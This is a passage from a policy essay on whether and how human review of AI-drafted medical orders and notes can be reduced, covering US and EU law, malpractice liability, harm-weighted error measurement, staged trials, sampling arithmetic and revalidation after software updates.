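Texas comes closest to requiring a search for errors. Senate Bill 1188, in force since September 2025, allows clinicians to use AI to recommend a diagnosis or treatment only if they review all records created with it to the state medical board's standards for medical records. They must also tell patients that they are using AI. The statute doesn't define "review". The natural reading is that clinicians must read the records themselves and correct any errors, though a physician could argue that reading an order alongside a checker's findings is enough. The clinicians in the Timișoara survey, who said they verified about 70% of AI outputs line by line, might have trouble complying.

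Illinois has restricted AI in psychotherapy since August 2025. Licensed therapists may use it for administrative work and some supporting tasks, for which they remain fully responsible. They may not let it make therapeutic decisions on its own, hold therapeutic conversations with clients, or detect clients' emotions or mental states. AI can draft a treatment plan only if the therapist reviews and approves it. The law therefore requires therapists both to review AI output and to make the decisions, and it bans AI from holding therapeutic conversations with clients no matter how good an automated checker is.

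Utah has instead waived state rules for individual companies, which allowed Doctronic and Nolla to run their prescribing pilots. A state waiver can't override federal law, which lets pharmacies dispense prescription drugs only when a licensed practitioner has prescribed them. That may be why a clinician's name still appears on Nolla's prescriptions. The Healthy Technology Act, introduced in Congress in January 2025, proposed to let AI itself qualify as a prescriber if the state authorized it and the FDA had approved the software.

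### Guidance on AI scribes

AI scribes, which listen to a consultation and write the note, are often outside medical device law because they only produce documentation. Professional guidance covers them instead, and it relies mainly on clinicians to check the notes. In its 2025 guidance on these products, NHS England expects clinicians to review and correct the output before it goes into the record. Ahpra, which regulates health practitioners in Australia, tells them they are responsible for checking the accuracy and relevance of any record an AI scribe creates.

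This duty makes more sense for visit notes than for potassium orders. The physician knows whether she examined the patient's abdomen during the visit, and no checker can determine that from a recording if she said nothing aloud. She is less suited to the rest of the job, such as noticing that a four-page note omits one of nine medicines. That check is tedious for a person, but software can do it in a second by comparing the note with the medication list.

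Under better guidance, she would therefore confirm the parts that only she can know, such as the examination findings and what she and the patient agreed, and the clinic could use automated checks for the rest if it could show that they work. Telling clinicians to check everything doesn't give them the time to do it, though it is simpler and protects the clinic and the vendor on paper.

### Who is liable when a physician relies on a checker?

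Suppose an automated checker passes an order for 300 mEq of potassium, the physician signs it, and the patient dies. In the United States, a malpractice case would depend on what a reasonably careful physician would have done. As long as most physicians are expected to check their orders, "the software passed it" is a weak defence, especially for a dose this obviously wrong. The Federation of State Medical Boards similarly advised in 2024 that physicians remain responsible for their use of AI.

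The standard can change with practice. Courts don't expect a physician to repeat a blood test before relying on the result, because relying on laboratories is normal and known to be safe. If checkers became equally well tested and widely used, relying on one could become reasonable too. The first hospitals to adopt delegated search would not have the protection of an established practice, so they have reason to be cautious even if the checker is better than their staff.

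The software's output may influence jurors. In an experiment by Bernstein and colleagues (2025), mock jurors read about a radiologist who had missed a bleed in the brain. They sided with the patient 73% of the time if an AI had flagged the bleed, 50% if the AI had missed it too, and 56% if there was no AI. The difference between the last two was small enough to be due to chance. A physician who dismisses a valid warning therefore takes a serious legal risk, and she may get little protection if the checker also missed her error. Knowing this, she may accept warnings she believes are false and change correct orders to protect herself.

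The hospital could be liable as her employer, or for its own carelessness if it chose a poor checker or failed to test it after an update. The software maker could be liable for a defective product, but American courts have not always treated software as a product. Contracts also often require the hospital to have clinicians verify everything, which can leave the hospital with the legal risk of a search that the software was supposed to take over.

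EU law is about to become more favourable to patients. A new Product Liability Directive, which covers products that go on sale after 9 December 2026, expressly treats software, including AI, as a product. A patient harmed by a defective checker won't have to prove that its maker was careless. The maker also can't reduce what it owes the patient by arguing that the physician should have caught the error, although it may try to recover part of the money from the hospital. Manufacturers will have a stronger reason to measure how many errors their checkers miss, because an instruction to "verify all output" will shift less of the cost to others.

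### Do duties to check protect patients?

The case for these laws is strong where the human's job is to decide. If an insurer refuses to pay for an operation, the patient can ask the reviewer who made the decision to explain it, complain to the reviewer's licensing board, or sue. These options don't depend on the reviewer being better than software at finding errors. Requiring a physician's signature also gives her some power over the hospital, because she can refuse to use a bad system.

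There is also an argument for requiring people to search for errors. Regulators seldom have good figures for how many errors a given automated checker misses, while physicians at least have a long record of practice and can lose their licences. Requiring people to check is a sensible default until a vendor produces those figures.

The objection is that the law can require human review without anyone knowing whether it works. Ben Green, a technology policy researcher, reviewed 41 policies that call for human oversight of government algorithms. He concluded in 2022 that people largely cannot do what these policies require, and that the policies make it easier to justify using faulty systems. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* gives a practical reason why oversight may go untested. Checklists are a cheap way to test compliance but may not measure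 whether oversight works, while experiments with real overseers are expensive. A regulator with a small budget will therefore tend to check whether a hospital has appointed a reviewer rather than measure how many errors the reviewer finds.

Suppose 500 of 10,000 potassium orders are wrong. A physician alone misses 30% of them, or 150, and a checker alone misses 10%, or 50. If the law requires the physician to search for errors but allows the hospital to add the checker, and their misses are independent, only 15 errors get through. The duty to search therefore saves patients from 35 errors that the checker alone would miss. At one minute per order, the physician spends 167 hours, or nearly five hours for each extra error caught. If she relaxes because the checker has already passed the order, and misses 60% of the remaining errors, she catches only 20, at more than eight hours each.

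A blanket duty to review takes the same 167 hours whether the errors are overdoses or wrong labels, and whether the hospital's checker misses 1% of errors or 30%. The hospital therefore has less to gain from buying the better checker. Unlike Texas and the scribe guidance, California avoids most of this problem by requiring a person to make the decision but letting insurers choose how to find errors.

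### Which arrangements current law permits

No general rule in the EU or the United States forbids delegated search. Whether a hospital can use it depends on the task, the product and the place.

| Arrangement | European Union, December 2026 | United States, December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Unaided review | Allowed | Allowed |
| Assisted review | Allowed, though the checker may need approval as a device | Allowed, and the checker may be exempt from device rules |
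| Delegated search | Allowed if the product's instructions permit it and the physician really decides | Allowed in most states, but a checker sold for this purpose probably needs FDA authorization; doubtful for AI-created records in Texas |
| Unreviewed action | Needs explicit consent or a specific law if the effect on the patient is significant, plus device approval | Allowed for some authorized devices, such as retinopathy tests; prescribing needs a state waiver; banned for insurers' denials in California and for therapy in Illinois |

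A hospital that wanted to use delegated search for potassium orders would find it easiest in a state without a law like Texas's. It would need a checker with FDA authorization for that use, or a good legal argument that it was only applying a standing protocol. The physician would still sign each order, which satisfies the Medicare rules. The hospital would also want its contract with the vendor to settle who pays for errors the checker misses.

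In the EU, the same hospital could start now if the manufacturer's instructions and national law allowed it. From August 2028 it would also need to appoint trained overseers, unless its system was old enough to be exempt. The overseers would have to be able to override any order and shut the system down, and someone would have to monitor its performance, but none of this would require recalculating doses.

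## What evidence would justify removing human review?

Before a hospital tells physicians to stop checking AI-written orders for errors, it should know how much harm missed errors cause when physicians check the orders, when an automated checker does, and when both do. Comparisons of human and automated reviewers have not yet covered drug orders placed by an AI agent, so a hospital would have to measure this itself.

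### Weighting errors by harm

To make a tenfold overdose count for more than a mislabelled field, the hospital can give each level of severity a weight:

total harm = sum over severity levels of (escaped errors × weight)

Suppose an AI gets 500 of 10,000 potassium orders wrong, and a hospital weights serious errors at 100, moderate ones at 10 and minor ones at 1. The comparison below uses made-up miss rates.

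| Severity | Wrong orders | Missed by physician alone | Missed by checker alone | Missed when both search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious | 20 | 2 | 8 | 1 |
| Moderate | 180 | 54 | 12 | 6 |
| Minor | 300 | 94 | 30 | 13 |
| All errors | 500 | 150 | 50 | 20 |
| Total harm | | 834 | 950 | 173 |

The checker misses a third as many errors as the physician but does more harm, because it misses more overdoses. Adding a dosing rule that caught six of the eight serious errors it misses would cut its harm total to 350. The weights matter just as much. If a serious error counted as 50, the checker would do less harm even without the rule, with a total of 550 against the physician's 734. The hospital should therefore set the weights before it sees any results.

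The total should also include correct orders that someone wrongly changes or delays, and the physician's time. If the hospital already uses both automated verification and physician review, ending the physician's search for errors raises the harm from 173 to 950 and saves 167 hours, at a minute per order. This is worthwhile only if those hours can prevent more harm elsewhere.

*First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht et al., 2025), the closest existing study, compared physicians alone, physicians with AI, and AI alone on 100 cases based on real questions to specialists. Panels of three physicians rated the harm of taking or omitting each possible action, and an error counted as severe only if all three agreed. The 101 physicians tested did better with AI than without it, but many AI systems scored higher on their own. The physicians would have beaten both their own scores and the AI's if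 they had added all its suggestions to their plans. The participants were writing treatment plans, so the results don't show who is better at finding errors, but a hospital could use the same design.

### A trial in three stages

The first stage is shadow operation. The AI drafts potassium orders and the checker examines them, but nobody uses the drafts, and physicians write their own orders as usual. This shows how often the AI is wrong on the hospital's own patients and how many of those errors the checker misses, without putting anyone at risk. Amoei and colleagues advise buyers to insist on the right to run such tests.

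Someone then has to decide which drafts were wrong and how badly, which is hard. In *Right Diagnosis, Unsafe Route* (Chen, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), ten people with clinical backgrounds rated the same 50 AI errors and barely agreed on which could cause moderate or severe harm (a kappa of 0.16, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). An LLM judge was not an adequate substitute because it rated 50% of decisions potentially unsafe, compared with 23.5% for the physicians' reference standard.

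The main study used a sensible procedure that a hospital could copy. Three people rate each decision separately, and the middle rating counts. If the ratings are far apart, a senior physician decides. Senior physicians also review a random 10% of the remaining decisions to check for important disagreements that the procedure missed. None of the raters knows which system made the decision.

Raters should also score each action the AI takes, not just the result. Chen and colleagues replayed hospital stays to AI systems one step at a time. In one hospital's cases, 55% of the runs that ended in an acceptable diagnosis included at least one decision that could have caused moderate or severe harm.

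The second stage uses planted errors, because serious natural errors are too rare. If the shadow stage produces 20 serious errors and the checker catches them all, its true miss rate could still be about 14%. *Known Good, Known Bad* (2026), a protocol for testing AI judgment in science, starts from an independently verified answer, introduces one known error, and compares a neutral request with an explicit instruction to audit. A hospital could test physicians the same way, planting some errors in their ordinary work and others in sessions where they know to look. The difference would show how far a test overstates their everyday performance. Software would have to cancel the planted orders after physicians sign them.

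The third stage is a live trial. The hospital could randomly assign wards, a month at a time, to have the physician search, the checker search, or both. The physician would still decide on every order in all three groups. Assigning whole wards makes physicians less likely to carry habits from one arrangement into another. The hospital should also record what physicians do, because some in Wu and colleagues' study never used the AI they had been given, and some who are told not to search will search anyway.

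By a standard calculation, a trial needs about 1,550 orders per group to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between escaped-error rates of 1.5% and 0.5%. It needs about 22,000 per group to detect the difference in serious errors shown in the table, 2 against 8 per 10,000. Assigning whole wards to each group, instead of individual orders, raises both numbers. The live trial can therefore compare total errors fairly quickly, but most of the evidence on serious errors will have to come from planting them deliberately.

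### How much a clean record proves

If a serious error has probability p in each case, the chance of seeing none in n cases is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for p gives the highest rate that is still compatible with a clean record at 95% confidence:

upper bound ≈ 3 ÷ n

Drug safety researchers call this the rule of three. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends it for samples over 30 and warns that whether a record shows harmful events also depends on how thoroughly anyone looked for them.

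| Cases without a serious error | Rate could still be as high as | Serious errors in the next 10,000 cases at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | 300 |
| 500 | 0.6% | 60 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 10 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 1 |

Nolla's acne pilot in Utah releases its software in stages, the first with 100 patients and the second with up to 500. According to ABC News' *Medical company announces program for 'AI-powered prescriptions' in Utah* (2026), each move to a new stage requires zero serious adverse events, 95% agreement and the state's written approval. Zero serious events would still be consistent with a true rate of up to 3% after the first stage, and up to 0.6% after a second stage with 500 patients.

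The first figure also favors the software, because physicians approve every first-stage prescription before it goes out. Only the second stage tests the software without prior review. Nolla could learn more from the first stage by counting the dangerous prescriptions physicians stopped.

A system that isn't very safe is also quite likely to have a clean record. If one patient in 1,000 had a serious event, there would be a 61% chance of seeing no such events in 500 patients. That uncertainty is probably tolerable for creams whose usual side effects are redness and peeling, but it would not be for blood thinners.

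Legion Health, whose Utah pilot renews psychiatric prescriptions, faces stricter terms. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy requires over 98% agreement with physicians on the first 250 requests and over 99% on the next 1,000. If none of the 1,250 had a serious error, the upper bound on the serious error rate would be 0.24%. But the agreement rule alone would let the software pass with nine disagreements among the last 1,000 requests, and it doesn't distinguish a dangerous renewal from a difference in preference.

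The number of pilots also matters, because the more systems are tested, the more will have clean records by chance. In presentation slides, the State of Utah asked for help evaluating about 40 new proposals. If all 40 systems made a serious error in 1% of cases, about 15 would still get through their first 100 patients without one, even though they were no safer than the other 25.

Planting errors can shorten the wait considerably. Suppose a checker catches all 300 planted overdoses, so that its miss rate for overdoses is probably below 1%. If the AI makes 20 overdose errors in 10,000 orders, the checker should miss one in no more than about 2 of every 100,000 orders. Showing this from live orders alone would take 150,000 orders with no missed overdose. This method works only if the planted overdoses are as hard to catch as the natural ones, so the shadow stage has to come first.

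### What a 10% sample finds

In the third stage of Nolla's pilot, physicians will check a 10% sample of prescriptions each month. Each faulty prescription then has a 90% chance of staying out of the sample, so:

chance that the sample contains at least one of k faulty prescriptions = 1 − 0.9ᵏ

The chance that physicians have reviewed at least one faulty prescription reaches 90% when k, the number of faulty prescriptions written, is 22. If 1% of prescriptions were faulty, the software would have written about 2,200 by then. If physicians overlooked 30% of the faults in the prescriptions they reviewed, a 90% chance of catching at least one would take 32 faulty prescriptions. With a 5% sample, the lower end of the range in Doctronic's agreement, it would take 45 faulty prescriptions even if physicians caught every fault they saw.

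Physicians will also review every Nolla case that involves a side effect or an escalation, so they should learn much sooner about a cream that burns someone's face. The arithmetic applies to mistakes that lead to neither, such as treating another kind of rash as acne.

Random samples are useful for estimating how common errors are. Three errors in a monthly sample of 300 suggest a rate of about 1%, and a jump to 12 would be a clear warning. Physicians would find more individual errors by checking more of the riskiest cases. Chen and colleagues sampled more of the cases their LLM judge had flagged, then weighted the results to estimate the overall rates. A hospital could do the same, as long as it kept sampling some unflagged cases, because those include any errors the checker missed.

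### The paired-error audit

Average miss rates don't show whether the clinician and the model fail on the same cases. Amoei and colleagues propose that each hospital check this before adopting a model. A clinician records a diagnosis and plan without seeing the model's answer, and a frozen version of the model works from the same information. Evaluators then score both against a reference standard set in advance and sort the cases into four groups. The paper gives these groups for a hypothetical audit of 1,000 cases:

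| | Model right | Model wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Clinician right | 84.5% | 6.0% |
| Clinician wrong | 8.0% | 1.5% |

The clinician is wrong in 9.5% of cases overall and the model in 7.5%. If their errors were independent, both would be wrong in 0.095 × 0.075 = 0.71% of cases. In the audit, both were wrong in 1.5% of cases, about twice as many, so the clinician and the model share some weaknesses.

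Amoei and colleagues suggest rejecting a model if the rate of errors it shares with the clinician exceeds a limit such as 1.2 times the rate expected if their errors were independent. In this case, the limit is about 0.86%. If the confidence interval includes the limit, the hospital would have to collect more cases or restrict how it uses the model. They calculate that a clinician and model with independent errors would pass only 3% of 1,000-case audits and 60% of 20,000-case audits.

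The pass rates are so low because shared errors are rare. An audit of 1,000 cases should contain about seven shared errors on average, but the confidence interval stays below the limit only if there are two or fewer. With 20,000 cases, about 142 are expected and up to 145 are acceptable. Few hospitals could have experts judge 20,000 cases, especially after every update.

A hospital doesn't need to prove that errors are independent, though, only that few harmful ones escape. If it can tolerate both being wrong in 3% of cases, the example's 1.5% is low enough, because the whole confidence interval (0.9% to 2.5%) is below that limit. But Amoei and colleagues recommend a separate, tighter limit for cases that could cause serious harm.

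The four groups are more useful than the pass mark. To test error checking, the hospital would give the physician and the checker the same wrong orders and record who caught each error. The errors that only the physician catches would reach patients if she stopped searching. The first example has 30 of these, seven of them serious. If most involved one kind of patient, the hospital could keep human review for those patients and drop it for the rest.

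The audit should then be repeated with clinicians using the model, because people who judge well alone may start deferring to it. The framework is still a proposal, and Amoei and colleagues knew of no hospital that had published these four numbers for its own cases.

### Human review has to pass a test too

A hospital that requires a measurement of how often the automated checker misses errors should also require one for its physicians. Otherwise it can't tell whether having the checker look for errors instead of physicians would make patients safer or less safe.

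Burugupalli, Matos-Filipe and colleagues (2026), in *VITAL*, a framework for validating AI agents in drug development, treat human review as one of the system's controls, to be tested like any other. They rate a system's risk before giving any credit for human review. Their formula starts with a score from 1 to 10 for how independently the software can act:

risk = independence × reversibility × transparency × patient impact

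Software that can place a potassium order scores 7 for independence. That score might be multiplied by 1.5 because the order is hard to reverse, by 1 because the software is transparent, and by 3 because it affects patients directly, which gives 31.5. That is "very high", and a special rule for software that acts directly on patient care raises it to "critical". The multipliers are illustrative. This scoring is useful because the hospital can't lower the initial score just by adding a signature, and has to show that the person signing reduces the risk.

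Burugupalli and colleagues count oversight as effective only if the reviewer has enough information, authority, and time to prevent harm. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) recommends measuring detection, the quality of the intervention, time, mental load, and whether the situation recovered, instead of noting that an approval step exists.

Reviewers' confidence is a poor substitute for these measurements. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a controlled study of 36 people overseeing a coding agent. They felt confident but missed silent defects, because they ran generic checks that could not have exposed those defects.

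Finding an error doesn't always fix it. When Chen and colleagues told AI systems only that a decision had been rejected, the systems resolved the error by the next step in 24.8% of cases. When the feedback also explained the problem and gave the right action, they resolved it in 73.6%. At those rates, a physician who finds 70% of errors would get about 17% of all errors fixed by clicking "reject" and about 52% by giving the fuller feedback.

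Rejections that came with an explanation were followed by new, unrelated safety problems within two steps in 30.2% of cases, compared with 19.7% for plain rejections. The researchers suspect that the systems kept following the correction after new test results had made it out of date. Refusing a single potassium order is enough to stop the harm, but a trial of an agent that manages a patient over several days has to keep counting errors after each correction, whether a person or a checker made it.

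### What resets the evidence

These results apply to one version of the software, used by particular staff on particular patients. Amoei and colleagues would require a new audit after any material version change or safety signal and give named people the power to pause the tool.

Model updates are the most frequent problem. If a hospital can have experts judge 500 cases per quarter and the vendor replaces the model every quarter, even a record with no errors can't show that the error rate is below 0.6%. Similar accuracy doesn't guarantee similar safety. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* cites a comparison of two systems whose accuracy differed by 0.3 points. To reach the same reliability, people had to review 39.2% of one system's work and 29.6% of the other's.

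The hospital can reuse its judged cases and planted errors to test each new version of the software. It can run the test overnight and have people examine only the answers that changed. The vendor must not see these cases, or it could tune the software to them. The hospital could then run the new version in shadow operation for a short period to look for new kinds of error.

New patient groups need their own evidence. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, a review of methods in drug safety, notes that the rule of three also applies to subgroups. If 500 cases had no serious errors but only 50 involved patients with kidney failure, the rate of serious errors in that group could still be as high as 6%, even though the overall bound is 0.6%.

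Changes in how staff use the tool are easier to overlook because they don't involve installing anything. Physicians may search less as they come to trust the checker, or start using an order-drafting tool for patients it was never tested on. Amoei and colleagues also describe "complementarity drift", in which a model improves on average while its remaining errors shift to the cases where clinicians are weakest. Re-running stored cases won't detect changes in people's behaviour, so the hospital has to keep testing its staff with planted errors.

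*The Open-Box Fallacy* (Konrad, Adam and colleagues, 2026) argues that permission to use an AI system should cover one specific use and be revocable, with the triggers for withdrawal written down beforehand. A hospital could then act on bad news more easily, because it would already have decided what counts as bad. The FDA is also interested in closer monitoring, but practice is far behind. The paper cites a review in which only 9.0% of documents for FDA-approved AI devices contained a prospective study of performance after release.

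### When no clinician is available

Demanding this much evidence also leads to deaths if patients go without care in the meantime. Wu and colleagues estimated that doing nothing carried a potential for severe harm in 37% of the cases in their study. Following the AI's advice carried that potential in fewer cases, from 2.9% to 24.6% depending on the system.

This argument is strong where the alternative is no care. But the patients in those cases already had a primary care physician, who would have done something. The comparison should be with the care people would otherwise get, which might be a nurse, a telephone consultation or a long journey to see a doctor.

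Utah's pilots show how much the harm from delayed care varies. Nolla says the average wait for a dermatologist in the state is 61 days and 11 counties have no dermatologist, according to KDXU's *Utah First to Launch Acne A.I. Prescriptions*. Two more months of acne is unpleasant but seldom dangerous, and a family doctor can prescribe the same creams. Running out of a psychiatric drug can be much worse, and the state's AI office says shortages leave up to 500,000 residents without adequate mental health care. The case for accepting weaker evidence is therefore stronger for Legion's psychiatric drug renewals than for Nolla's creams, although mistakes with psychiatric drugs are also more dangerous.

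*Invisible Agents, Uninformed Patients* (2026), which considers AI diagnosis in sub-Saharan Africa, holds that scarcity doesn't remove the need for human review. It would require every system, however well it performs, to let a patient or clinician request a professional's review before the output takes effect. This demands much less than having a clinician check every output, and one physician on the telephone could cover many clinics. But the rule should allow exceptions, because if the telephone line is down and a child has signs of severe malaria, waiting for the review could kill the child.

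Scarcity can also make a fair trial easier to run. A health service that can't equip all its clinics at once could draw lots to decide which start first, then compare them with those still waiting. Nobody would have to wait longer than the rollout required, and the service would learn whether the AI was better than the care its patients had been getting.
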